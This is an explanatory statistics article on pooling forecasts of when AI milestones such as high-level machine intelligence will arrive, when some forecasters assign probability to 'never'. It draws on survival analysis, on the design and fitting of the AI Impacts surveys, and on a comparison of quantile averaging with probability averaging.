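# Pooling arrival-date forecasts when some probability falls on "never" or beyond the forecast horizon

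## What it means for an arrival-date forecast to include "never"

An arrival-date forecast is a set of probabilities about when some event will first happen. In work on artificial intelligence, the event is usually a capability milestone. Surveys of AI researchers have relied on two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which the same holds for every occupation. There is little reason to trust any single forecaster on such questions, so survey organizers collect many forecasts and pool them into one. Most readers then see a single year, the pooled median.

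Pooling is harder when forecasters aren't sure the milestone will ever come, and many aren't. Some think a catastrophe could end the research first, or governments could ban it permanently, so they assign some probability to "never". Others expect the milestone to arrive eventually but place some probability after the last year the question covers. In both cases, some of the dates being pooled are infinite or unknown, and whoever pools the forecasts has to decide how to treat them.

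### Curves that reach 100% and curves that don't

The running example uses three invented forecasters, with all dates in years from today. Forecaster A is certain the milestone will arrive and spreads the probability evenly over the next 20 years. B gives 20% to "never" and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over 40 years. C gives 60% to "never" and spreads the remaining 40% evenly over 80 years.

The cumulative curve, F(t), is the probability a forecaster gives to the milestone having arrived by time t. A's curve starts at zero and climbs five percentage points a year until it reaches 100% in year 20, so F(t) = t/20 over that period. Reading the curve from a probability to a date gives a quantile. The date at p is the date by which the curve reaches probability p, so A's date at 25% is year 5 and A's date at 90% is year 18. The median is the date at 50%, which for A is year 10.

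Medical statisticians present the same information as the probability that the event has not yet happened. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a standard introduction, uses the survival probability S(t), the chance that a patient gets past time t without the event. One minus S(t) is the cumulative incidence, which is the same as the cumulative curve. In the paper's ovarian cancer data, five-year survival of 29% means a cumulative incidence of 71%. The median is the time at which S(t) equals 0.5. Survival analysis is a useful comparison because it has had to deal for decades with patients whose event has not happened yet and with patients for whom it never will.

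B's curve rises two points a year, reaches 80% in year 40 and stays there. C's curve rises half a point a year and stops at 40%. The highest value a cumulative curve reaches is its ceiling, and the gap between the ceiling and 100% is the never-mass, the probability that the milestone never arrives.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative curve F(t) | t/20 up to year 20 | t/50 up to year 40 | t/200 up to year 80 |
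| Ceiling | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Never-mass | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Date at 25% | 5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Median (date at 50%) | 10 | 25 | none |
| Date at 75% | 15 | 37.5 | none |

The technical name for a distribution like B's or C's is *defective*, or *improper*. Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, give the usual definition: the curve's limit, as t grows, stays below one. If T is the arrival time, the shortfall is the probability that T is infinite:

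P(T = ∞) = 1 − lim F(t)

They also show how to build such a distribution out of ordinary parts. With probability p, the outcome is "never". Otherwise, draw a date from a normal, complete distribution F₀. The resulting curve is

F(t) = (1 − p) × F₀(t)

for every finite t. For B, p is 0.2 and F₀(t) is t/40. Add infinity to the list of possible outcomes and the probabilities sum to one again, which is why Vila and colleagues call the distinction between proper and improper distributions "merely terminological". The word "defective" is unfortunate here, since it suggests a forecast with something missing. B has accounted for all of the probability. A fifth of it happens to sit on an outcome that has no calendar year.

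### Why the median can vanish and the mean always does

C has no median because C's curve never reaches 50%. More generally, the date at p exists only if the ceiling is at least p, so a forecaster needs a ceiling of at least 50% to have an unconditional median, meaning one that counts "never" among the outcomes. If the ceiling is exactly 50% and the curve reaches it in some year and then stays flat, the definition above picks that year. But GraphPad's *Ambiguities in computing the median survival time*, a help page for users of statistics software, treats the median as not really defined for a survival curve that is flat at 50% between months 9 and 17. The median is even less well defined for a forecast with a 50% ceiling, because its flat stretch never ends. A curve that approaches 50% forever without reaching it has no median.

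Clinical trials often run into this problem and report median survival as "not reached". *Assessment of Median and Mean Survival Time in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Das, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared 203 pairs of survival curves from phase 3 trials. Another 113 trials had medians that could not be calculated, probably because the survival curve for one or both treatment groups had not fallen to 50%. "Not reached" can mean that the trial stopped too soon and longer follow-up would produce a median. It can also mean that more than half the patients will never have the event, so no amount of follow-up would produce a median, as is the case for C.

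The mean date fares worse than the median. For a time that cannot be negative, the mean is the area between the cumulative curve and the 100% line:

E[T] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(t)) dt

For A, that area is a triangle 20 years wide and 1 high, so the mean is 10 years. For B, the area up to year 40 is 24 years. After that, a strip of height 0.2 continues forever, adding 20 years every century, so the mean is infinite. The mean stays infinite if the never-mass is smaller, because a strip of height 0.01 that goes on forever also has infinite area. If even one forecaster in a thousand puts one percent on "never", the average of everybody's mean dates is infinite.

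Medicine has a workaround, the restricted mean, which *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* defines as the area under the survival curve up to a chosen cut-off. Das and colleagues encourage trialists to report it, partly because its confidence intervals were narrower than the median's. In a trial with five years of follow-up, the average number of years survived out of five is useful to know. The restricted mean works poorly for forecasts with never-mass, because with a distant cut-off it mostly reflects the cut-off itself. B's restricted mean is 24 years with a cut-off at year 40, 36 years at year 100, and 216 years at year 1,000.

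People in AI will say they have a "two-year timeline" without specifying which feature of their distribution falls two years from now. It cannot be the mean for anyone who puts any probability on "never". It could be an average over only those futures in which the milestone arrives, but it is more likely the median, which surveys and forecasting sites usually choose when they spell out a definition. A can say "10 years" under any of these readings. B's unconditional median is 25 years, but B's conditional median (the median date among cases of arrival) and conditional mean are both 20. C's conditional median is 40 years, and C has no unconditional median. A listener who hears "40 years" from C would not know that C thinks the milestone probably won't happen.

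### "Never", "later" and no answer

A survey question's horizon, H, is the last date it covers. The probability left over at that date is the beyond-horizon mass, 1 − F(H), which includes both later arrival and "never". With a 40-year horizon, B has 20% left over, all of it never-mass. C has 80% left over, of which 60 points are "never" and 20 are arrival between years 40 and 80. Someone who sees only the leftover figures cannot recover that split.

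Asking about more dates inside the horizon would not help. A forecaster who is certain of arrival but spreads the probability evenly over 200 years has the curve t/200, which is identical to C's through year 80. The two would give the same answers to any question with a horizon of 80 years or less, even though this forecaster has a median of 100 years and C has no median.

The closest parallel is the cure model, a kind of survival model that allows for patients who will never have the event. Amico and Van Keilegom point out that nobody observes an infinite event time. A patient still free of the event when observation ends is *right-censored*, and may be cured or may just be slow to have the event. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that the data can determine the cured fraction only if follow-up extends past the latest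 time at which an uncured patient could have the event. Their example is a leukemia trial that followed patients for about 7.3 years. The full survival curve ends in a long plateau, with no events for more than a year, but if the same data are cut off at one year, the curve is still falling.

Stopping early also tends to inflate the estimated cure fraction because slow cases are counted as cured, as Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) explain in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*. Reading all beyond-horizon mass as "never" inflates the never-mass in the same way. With a 40-year horizon, it would raise C's never-mass from 60% to 80%. Silva-Resende and colleagues also warn that a plateau doesn't prove the remaining cases are cured, because events can resume after the study closes. Similarly, a forecaster who expects a long moratorium on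 AI development followed by a slow restart could have a curve that is flat for decades before the horizon and rises again after it.

A cured fraction describes a population, and researchers have to infer it from who has fallen ill so far. The probability a forecaster puts on "never" is one person's opinion about one event, so researchers can ask for it directly. The answer can separate "never" from "very late", which the dates alone leave mixed, provided that forecasters understand "never" the same way. Even in oncology, "cured" has more than one meaning. Doctors often count a patient as cured after five years, which Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe as a clinical convention with no bearing on whether the data can identify the cured fraction. For studies of mortality, they recommend reading "cured" as long-term survivorship, since nobody is immune to death. Some forecasters who answer "never"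 may likewise mean "not in any future worth planning for".

A missing answer is different from probability left beyond the horizon. A forecaster who leaves 80% over at year 40 has stated that F(40) is 20%, whereas a blank response gives no value for F(40). Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology*. They treat a censored patient as someone known to have been event-free up to a certain date, and they handle missing data separately, first asking why it is missing.

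Suppose a survey asks for the year by which the milestone is 50% likely. A respondent who puts more than 50% on "never" has no such year to give, and may well leave the question blank if the form has no box for "never". That blank reflects a strong view, but it looks the same as one left by a respondent who got bored. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*. Discarding these blanks pulls the pooled date earlier, for much the same reason that, according to the tutorial *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, discarding censored patients makes event times look shorter than they are. Counting every blank as "never" would make the pooled date too late.

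### Vertical and horizontal pooling

The curves of A, B and C, plotted with years along the bottom and probability up the side, can be averaged in two obvious ways. Vertical averaging fixes a year and averages the probabilities the curves have reached by then. Horizontal averaging fixes a probability and averages the years in which the curves reach it. Repeating either procedure along the whole axis traces out a pooled curve. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) use the same vertical-and-horizontal picture in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research. The pooling methods that matter here fit into it as follows.

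- **Averaging probabilities**, also called the linear pool, is the vertical method: for each date, take the mean of the forecasters' probabilities of arrival by that date, F(t) = (1/n) × ΣFᵢ(t).
- **Averaging dates**, or quantile averaging, is the horizontal method: for each probability p, take the mean of the dates Qᵢ(p) at which the forecasters reach it, Q(p) = (1/n) × ΣQᵢ(p).
- **Median pooling** takes the middle forecaster's value in place of the mean, for each date or each probability.
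- **The geometric mean of odds** works vertically on a different scale: for each date, turn every probability p into odds p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the n-th root and convert the result back into a probability.

The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds are both cases of a general formula given by Wang and colleagues, in which one transforms each probability, averages the transformed values and then reverses the transformation. Leaving the probabilities unchanged gives the linear pool, and using the logarithm of the odds gives the geometric mean of odds. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, cite a 2013 result by Hora and others that median pooling produces the same curve whether one takes the medians vertically or horizontally.

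Forecasts that put some probability on "never" can always be averaged vertically, but not always horizontally. A vertical line at any year crosses all three curves, because even C gives a probability of arrival by, say, year 30. A horizontal line at 70% meets A's curve in year 14 and B's in year 35 but passes above C's, so C has no finite year to include in the average. Taylor and Meng rule out horizontal combining wherever a curve is flat, and every curve with a ceiling below 100% eventually flattens.

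Analysts who still want to average dates usually alter the forecasts first. Substitution replaces "never" with a large finite number of years. Conditioning, or truncation, keeps only the cases in which the milestone arrives, or arrives by the horizon, and rescales each distribution by dividing F(t) by its ceiling or by F(H), respectively. Rescaling can erase large differences between forecasts. Conditional on arrival within 40 years, B's and C's curves both become t/40, even though B thought arrival in that period was four times as likely as C did.

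## Asking about "never" and fitting a curve to each forecaster's answers

Whether an analyst has to guess at a forecaster's never-mass depends largely on the form the forecaster filled in. C gives 60% to "never" and spreads the other 40% evenly over 80 years. On five common types of form, that one opinion would look like this:

| Question format | C's answers | What they imply about C's never-mass |
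|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for several date ranges, plus a "never" box | 60% in the "never" box | 60% |
| Free text: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | 20, "never", "never" | above 50%, at most 90% |
| Probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 50 years | 5%, 10%, 25% | at most 75% |
| A curve over the next 50 years with an open upper end | 75% beyond the upper end | at most 75% |
| Probability of ever arriving, then dates given arrival | 40%, then 8, 40 and 72 years | 60% |

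### What each format reveals

The most direct option is to include a "never" box that takes a probability. Respondents divide 100% among the date ranges and "never", and each respondent's ceiling is 100% minus the probability given to "never". A "never" tick box beside each requested date, like those in Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–13 poll of AI experts, collects less information. C would tick "never" when asked for the date with a 50% chance of arrival by then, and again for 90%, so an analyst would learn only that C's ceiling is below 50%. Still, a tick box shows respondents that "never" is an acceptable answer.

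A free-text field collects the same information, but only from people who think to type "never". Others will presumably enter a very large number, so an answer of 5,000 years could be either a literal forecast or a substitute for "never".

Asking for probabilities at fixed years avoids this difficulty, because every forecaster can give a probability for year 50. But the answers don't separate the probability of arrival after the final year from the probability of "never". Choosing a more distant final year reduces the probability of later arrival without showing how much is left.

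The forecasting website Metaculus collects much finer detail within a question's range, but it also lacks detail beyond it. Its *Numerical question updates* introduced "open" range edges, which let forecasters put probability beyond the range. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend open bounds if there is even a small chance that the value will fall outside the range, but warn against excessively wide ranges. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site collects only the total probability beyond the range, not a curve. If the range ended at year 50, Metaculus would have C's full curve up to that year and a single figure of 75% for everything beyond it.

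The last format in the table splits the forecast into two questions. C first gives a 40% probability that the milestone ever arrives. Assuming it does, C gives year 8 as the date by which arrival is 10% likely, year 40 for 50% and year 72 for 90%. Multiplying these probabilities by the 40% ceiling gives three points on C's actual curve: 4% by year 8, 20% by year 40 and 36% by year 72.

This format works only if respondents keep the condition in mind when they answer the second question, and some won't. An organizer could catch many of these mistakes by also asking for the unconditional probability of arrival within 40 years and comparing it with the 20% that C's other answers imply.

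### What respondents are told to assume

A question's wording also affects how much probability respondents put on "never". Respondents who got the HLMI question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a large survey of AI researchers, had to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This excludes a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently ends research. It is less clear whether it excludes a permanent international ban on advanced AI, which some respondents would call a negative disruption and others a sensible policy. Respondents could still put probability on "never" because they think that machines can't do some tasks, or that machines will never do every task more cheaply than people.

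Two more instructions remove reasons to answer "never". The first, "Think feasibility, not adoption", excludes the possibility that society could automate everything but chooses not to. Respondents also had to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. Without that instruction, anyone who thinks defendants will always insist on human jurors would have reason to put 100% on "never".

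The FAOL question included those two instructions but not the one about disruption. A forecaster might give 15% to a catastrophe that permanently ends AI research before the milestone, and 5% to machines never reaching it even without such a catastrophe. On the HLMI question, this person's answers should have a ceiling of 95%. If the catastrophe is included, the ceiling is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%. Both answers are correct, but a pooled HLMI date is conditional on science continuing and should be labeled that way. AI Impacts described its 2022 aggregate as conditional on there being no such disruption.

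### How the AI Impacts surveys handled "never"

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* listed the 2024 results as still to come, so the 2023 round is the latest with a full published account, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In that round, 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those the team contacted.

The team randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. Half gave the number of years until the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. (For HLMI the last year was 40, a mistake from an earlier survey that the team kept for consistency.) The pooled median for HLMI was 17 years away among people who gave dates and twice that, 34 years, among people who gave probabilities.

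Only the first group could answer "never", and some of them typed "never" or "infinity" where the form expected a number. In 2022 the team replaced these answers with the largest year any other respondent had given, so one extreme answer determined the value used for every "never". In 2023 the team used a constant, 100,000,000 years. Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was "insensitive to the value of this upper bound".

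Very few people typed "never". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw 2023 answers. The mean answer for the date at which FAOL is 90% likely is 1.01 million years. If each "never" was recorded as 100 million years, no more than about 1% of the answers can have been "never", or about four people out of roughly 390. The mean for the date at which HLMI is 50% likely is 1,310 years, so under the same assumption nobody can have answered "never" to that question.

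Those counts probably understate respondents' doubt. The 85th-percentile answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was 500 years, which might be a considered forecast or a way of saying "never". Across all milestones, Grace and colleagues also dropped 568 of 17,793 answers as incomplete, and some of those may have come from people who had no date to give. Their cleaning rules could also shorten very long forecasts. They treated an entry between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year, so an answer meant as 2,500 years from now would have been recorded as 477 years.

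The next step was to turn each respondent's three points into a full curve. The team used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^{t/θ} u^{k−1} e^{−u} du

The shape k controls how the curve rises, the scale θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve end at exactly 1. For each respondent, the fit looks for the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared errors

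Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

where pᵢ and tᵢ are the three probabilities and their dates. With two adjustable numbers and three points, the curve usually has to miss something. The team then averaged the fitted curves vertically, taking the mean probability at each date, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

That year was 2047 for HLMI (1,714 responses), down from 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2116 for FAOL (774 responses), down from 2164. The two milestones are so similar that a 69-year gap between them is hard to believe, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it. They mention the missing instruction about disruption as one difference between the questions.

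That instruction is probably not the full explanation. By Adamczewski's figures, the pooled HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. For the chance of disruption alone to move the median to 2110, respondents would have to give an average probability of nearly 40% to a disruption that permanently stops HLMI, since 80% of the remaining 62.5% is 50%. A 15% chance would move the median only to the year the curve reaches 59%, well before 2110.

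### Does the stand-in for "never" matter?

Two more invented respondents help test the claim of insensitivity. D gives the milestone a 10% probability within 20 years and 50% within 50 years, and types "never" for 90%. E gives it 10% within 40 years and types "never" for both 50% and 90%.

With "never" set to 100 million years, the best gamma curve for D has a shape of about 2.84 and a scale of about 19.9 years. It passes exactly through D's first two points but misses the third by ten percentage points, because any gamma curve with a scale measured in decades reaches 100% long before year 100 million. Bending the curve to reduce that error would add more error at the other two points.

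D thinks the probability will never reach 90%, but the fitted curve reaches 90% in about year 101, 98% by year 150 and 99.8% by year 200. Using 1,000 years instead of 100 million to stand for "never" would leave the curve practically unchanged, and even an answer of "101 years" would produce the same curve. For D, then, Grace and colleagues are right that the bound doesn't matter, but only because the gamma curve already fails to represent what D meant by "never".

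Something similar happened to real answers that contained no "never". Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance by year 150, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98% for the same year.

E's case works differently, because two of E's points now share a date. Call the stand-in date B. The fit has to bring F(B) close to 50% and close to 90% at once, and the squared errors

(F(B) − 0.5)² + (F(B) − 0.9)²

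are smallest when F(B) is 70%. A gamma curve has just enough freedom to pass through 10% in year 40 and 70% in year B. So E, who thinks the milestone will never become even 50% likely, gets a curve that reaches 70% on whatever date the analyst picked to stand for "never".

| Stand-in for "never" (years) | By year 1 | By year 100 | By year 200 | By year 1,000 | Fitted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
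| 1,000 | 0.8% | 19% | 29% | 70% | about 500 years |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 14% | 18% | 32% | about 3,400 years |
| 100,000,000 | 6.1% | 11% | 12% | 15% | about 7.6 million years |

The late part of this curve depends almost entirely on the bound. At year 1,000, E's fitted probability is 70% under one choice of bound and 15% under another. Over the next few centuries, the 100-million-year bound fits E's answers better, because the curve stays near 10%. But it distorts the early years. To climb from 10% to 70% over 100 million years, a gamma curve needs a shape parameter of about 0.13, which makes it rise steeply at first and then very slowly. E gave 10% over 40 years, but the fitted curve puts 6% in the first year alone.

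Software might not find these best possible fits. Every gamma curve that rises mostly within a century or two is at 100% by year 100 million, and small adjustments to the curve don't change that. A numerical search that starts among such curves could end at one that passes through E's first point and misses the other two. The fit would then show E as nearly certain of arrival within a few centuries.

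None of this moves the pooled median much. The FAOL median was 93 years away in 2023. At that distance, E's best-fitting curve reaches 18% with the 1,000-year bound and 11% with the 100-million-year bound. If one respondent in a hundred were like E, switching between the two bounds would shift the pooled probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The claim that the results are insensitive to the number standing in for "never" is therefore believable for the headline dates, but it doesn't cover the separate decision to give everybody a curve that ends at 100%.

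In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledged that problem when they fitted gamma curves to a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. They noted that fitting a gamma curve assumes the probabilities eventually reach 100%, but respondents may think HLMI might never come. They suspected this was partly why their pooled curve was so steep, and cautioned readers about its far tail.

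The half of the AI Impacts sample that gave probabilities for fixed years is the larger worry, because those respondents had nowhere to write "never". On the FAOL form, C would have entered 5%, 10% and 25% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve fits those answers to within 0.2 percentage points. It has a median of about 114 years, reaches 90% around year 355 and keeps rising toward 100%. No one could tell from the three answers alone that C gives the milestone only a 40% chance of ever arriving.

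Some respondents' answers constrained the fitted curve even less. At least 15% of those who answered the fixed-year FAOL question put the probability at 0% even 50 years out, according to Adamczewski's table. Since cumulative probabilities can't fall, a coherent respondent in that group must also have put 0% at years 10 and 20. Any gamma curve that starts late enough matches three zeros, whether it takes off in year 100 or in year 10,000, so which one is fitted depends on the search's starting values or some other detail of the software. This group is more than ten times the size of the group that typed "never" at 90%.

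Adamczewski also found that replacing the gamma with other families of curve barely changed the pooled result. This suggests that the choice among curves that end at 100% matters little, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with a curve that levels off below 100%.

### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

Vila and colleagues' recipe for a defective distribution produces such a curve:

F(t) = c G(t)

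Here c is the ceiling, and G is a complete distribution over dates for the cases in which the milestone arrives. Medical statisticians use the same form in the mixture cure model. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets* presents a version in which cured patients also have their own survival curve, since they may still die of other causes. A milestone that never arrives needs no such curve. G can still be a gamma distribution. The only change is that it is multiplied by c, which lets the curve level off at 60% or 80% instead of climbing to 100%.

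The three points already in hand are not enough to estimate c, even though the new curve has three adjustable numbers (c, k and θ). D, for example, supplied only two dated points, plus the information that the ceiling is below 90%. For every ceiling between 50% and 90%, there is a gamma G that puts the curve exactly through both points.

| Ceiling | By year 20 | By year 50 | By year 100 | By year 200 |
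|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 10% | 50% | 69% | 70% |
| 89% | 10% | 50% | 83% | 89% |
| 100% (ordinary gamma) | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99.8% |

The curves with ceilings of 60%, 70% and 89% all fit D's answers. They all have a median of 50 years, so the choice among them doesn't affect D's own median. It would affect a pooled median, because the average curve includes D's probability at every date. If the pooled median falls in year 100, D's probability for that date could be anything from 60% to 83%, depending on a ceiling that D never stated.

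Three dated points are not much better. C's answers of 5%, 10% and 25% lie on C's own curve, which stops at 40%, but they also lie almost exactly on a gamma curve that runs to 100%. People tend to round their probabilities, often to the nearest 5%, and rounding can shift an answer by far more than the 0.2 points that separate the two curves at these dates.

Cure models have the same problem, even with much more data. *No cure for cure models* points out that evidence for a cured group has to come from the tail of the distribution, which is the hardest part to estimate, and calls it "wishful thinking" to draw conclusions from the tail about survival at infinity. Medical researchers can at least wait for more follow-up, but waiting adds nothing to a forecaster's three points, none of which is more than 50 years out.

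A survey can ask forecasters for c directly. Their answers won't be exact, and when the ceiling is near 50%, a small error can greatly change the unconditional median. If a forecaster, like C, spreads the date evenly over 80 years given arrival, the median is year 67 with a ceiling of 60% and year 77 with 52%, and there is no median with 49%. A forecaster's rough figure is still better evidence than a 100% ceiling imposed by the choice of curve.

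E would need to give dates as well as a ceiling. Suppose E puts the chance of the milestone ever arriving at 30%. Dividing E's one dated point by the ceiling gives G(40) = 10/30, or one third, but a second point is needed to fit both the shape and the scale of G. E can provide it by giving a median date on the assumption that the milestone arrives. If that median is 60 years, G(60) = 1/2, and the fitted curve passes through 10% in year 40 and 15% in year 60 before leveling off at 30%.

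## Averaging dates: why it fails and how it is repaired

Once each forecaster has a curve, the most obvious way to pool dates is quantile averaging, also called Vincentization:

Q(p) = (1/n) × ΣQᵢ(p)

A reaches 30% in year 6, B in year 15 and C in year 60, so the pool reaches 30% in year 27.

### Why people average dates

Averaging dates is appealing partly because it is convenient. Many surveys ask for the dates by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and an analyst can average the answers at each level without fitting curves. Cooke (2022) criticizes the method in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, but concedes that it is much simpler than the alternatives and notes that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted it.

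Averaging dates also preserves the shape of the forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of two years, one centered on year 10 and the other on year 20. Averaging their dates gives another bell centered on year 15, again with a standard deviation of two years. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two humps and a dip at year 15, the date in the middle. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, give the general rule. If every forecast has the form

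F(t) = F₀((t − μ)/σ)

so that forecasters differ only in the location μ and the spread σ, then the averaged forecast has the same form, and its μ and σ are the averages of theirs.

The third attraction is sharpness, meaning a narrower distribution. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) is the best-known case for averaging dates. It shows that the two averages have the same mean but that quantile averaging always has the lower variance. In the example with two bells, averaging probabilities gives a standard deviation of about 5.4 years, while averaging dates gives two years. Quantile averaging also did better in the paper's tests on GDP growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the averaged probabilities were overconfident and when they were underconfident.

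The linear pool is wider because it includes the forecasters' disagreement. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, and quantile averaging leaves out the second term. If the two bell curves were centered on years 10 and 200, averaging their dates would still give a standard deviation of two years. Cooke objects that this makes the quantile average overconfident. He compared pooling methods on 49 studies in which experts had also estimated quantities whose true values were known. A test at the 5% level rejected the statistical accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of the studies, and that of averaged probabilities in only two.

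Other comparisons are mixed. Taylor and Meng cite some studies of electricity prices that favor one method, some that favor the other, and a study of wave heights that found little difference between them. But electricity prices and wave heights always have a value, while an event may never arrive. The theory in favor of quantile averaging also compares means and variances, and a forecast that puts any probability on "never" has an infinite mean. The choice between the two averages for arrival dates therefore has to rest on more basic grounds than these studies or this theory.

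### How one "never" makes the average infinite

The averaged date at p is finite if and only if every forecaster's date Qᵢ(p) is finite. Dates are measured in years from today and can't be negative, so nothing in the sum can cancel an infinite term.

Since a curve has no date at any probability above its ceiling, the pooled curve stops at the lowest ceiling in the group, and the pool inherits the largest never-mass of any forecaster in it. In the running example, C has the lowest ceiling, 40%. Up to that point the pool is

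Q(p) = (20p + 50p + 200p)/3 = 90p

so it reaches 40% in year 36. Above 40%, C has no date and neither does the pool. It has no median, although A and B both do.

Cooke describes drawing from a quantile average by picking a percentile at random, reading off every forecaster's date at that percentile, and averaging the results. The 30th percentile gives years 6, 15 and 60, which average to 27. The problem arises at percentiles like the 70th, which gives year 14, year 35 and "never", because these can't be averaged into a date. The pool gives "never" whenever C does, which is 60% of the time.

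Reducing C's weight to a thousandth would not help, because a thousandth of infinity is still infinite. Adding forecasters would not help either, because each new one either lowers the lowest ceiling or leaves it unchanged. If 999 people were certain that the milestone would arrive within 20 years and C were the thousandth, the averaged dates would still have no median.

### Replacing or shrinking the infinite date

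Most repairs keep the forecasters' curves and change only how the infinite dates are handled. The three medians in the running example are 10 years, 25 years and infinity. The table shows four kinds of average of these medians, with different numbers substituted for C's infinite median.

| C's median entered as | Mean | Average of logarithms | Average of reciprocals | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
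| 74 years | 36 | 26 | 19.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 345 | 63 | 21.3 | 25 |
| 100,000,000 years | about 33 million | about 2,900 | 21.4 | 25 |
| infinity | infinite | infinite | 21.4 | 25 |

The first column substitutes a stand-in, N, for C's date, so the pooled median is (35 + N)/3, and every three years added to N add one year to the result. An analyst who wants a pooled median of 50 years can get it by setting N to 115. Nothing in the forecasts favors 115 over 74 or 1,000, because C didn't give a date.

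Using 74 years as the stand-in contradicts C's forecast, though the figure may look less arbitrary than the others because it is the distance from 2026 to 2100, a common horizon. C gives a 37% chance of arrival by year 74, and the substitution raises that to 50%. It also makes the pooled date get earlier as the probability rises. At 40%, C's date is year 80 and the pooled date is year 36, as before. At 41%, C's date is infinite and becomes 74, A's is 8.2 and B's is 20.5, so the pooled date is year 34.2, almost two years earlier than at 40%. A stand-in of at least 80 years avoids this, but in a large survey the analyst would have to choose a number later than every finite date anyone gave. Otherwise someone who answered "500 years" could count as more doubtful than someone who answered "never".

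A large stand-in has the opposite problem. With a stand-in of 1,000 years, the pool reaches 40% in year 36 and 41% in year 343. That three-century gap comes from the stand-in, not from when anyone expects the milestone.

Averaging the logarithms of the dates, which gives their geometric mean, is a common way to reduce the influence of very large numbers. Multiplying the stand-in by ten then multiplies the pooled median by only 2.15, the cube root of ten. But the logarithm of infinity is still infinite, so the method still requires a finite stand-in. It also fails when one forecaster believes the milestone has already arrived, because that forecaster's date is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero however late everyone else's dates are.

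Averaging reciprocals does give a finite answer without a stand-in. One divided by infinity is zero, so the result is

3 / (1/10 + 1/25 + 0) = 21.4 years

Averaging the reciprocals of the dates amounts to averaging rates if each forecaster thinks the milestone has a constant chance λ of arriving per year. Then F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), and the date at p is −ln(1 − p)/λ, so its reciprocal is proportional to λ. A date of "never" corresponds to a rate of zero, which fits a forecaster who thinks the milestone is impossible, but not C, who gives it a 25% chance within 50 years.

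The method also limits how much "never" can count. If k of n forecasters have infinite dates, the pooled date is the reciprocal average of the remaining dates multiplied by n/(n − k). For A and B alone that average is 14.3 years, and C's "never" multiplies it by 3/2. If 99 of 100 forecasters said "never" and one said 10 years, the pooled date would be 1,000 years, even though almost everyone expects no arrival at all. The pooled date is finite whenever at least one forecaster's date is, so the pooled probability of "never" equals the smallest in the group. In the running example, A is certain of arrival, so the pooled curve reaches 100% in year 60 despite B's and C's doubts.

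Early dates, however, pull the pooled date strongly toward them. Cooke points out that the harmonic mean strongly favors the smallest number, giving 0.0198 for 0.01 and 0.99. If A's median were one year instead of ten, the pooled median would fall from 21.4 years to 2.9.

### Trimming the extremes

A trimmed mean drops the same number of answers from each end of the list and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end of 10, 25 and infinity leaves 25. According to Wang and colleagues, Jose and Winkler (2008) recommended trimming or winsorizing (pulling the extreme answers in to the nearest remaining value), particularly for forecasts that vary a lot.

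Trimming dates works only if it removes every infinite one. At 90%, the dates in the running example are 18 years, infinity and infinity, so dropping one from each end still leaves an infinite date. In general, removing the k latest dates at each probability gives the pool the (k + 1)th lowest ceiling in the group. Trimming 5% from each end, for example, gives a finite date only at probabilities that no more than 5% of forecasters fail to reach. An analyst who increases the trimming until the median becomes finite is therefore in effect deciding how many doubters to ignore.

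Trimming only from the top is worse. It removes C's answer and leaves the average of A's and B's medians, 17.5 years, as if C had never taken part.

Another version, which Taylor and Meng describe in reviewing earlier work, drops whole forecasters according to their mean dates. It needs a further rule here because B and C both have infinite means, so comparing means doesn't show which is more extreme, even though C puts three times as much probability on "never".

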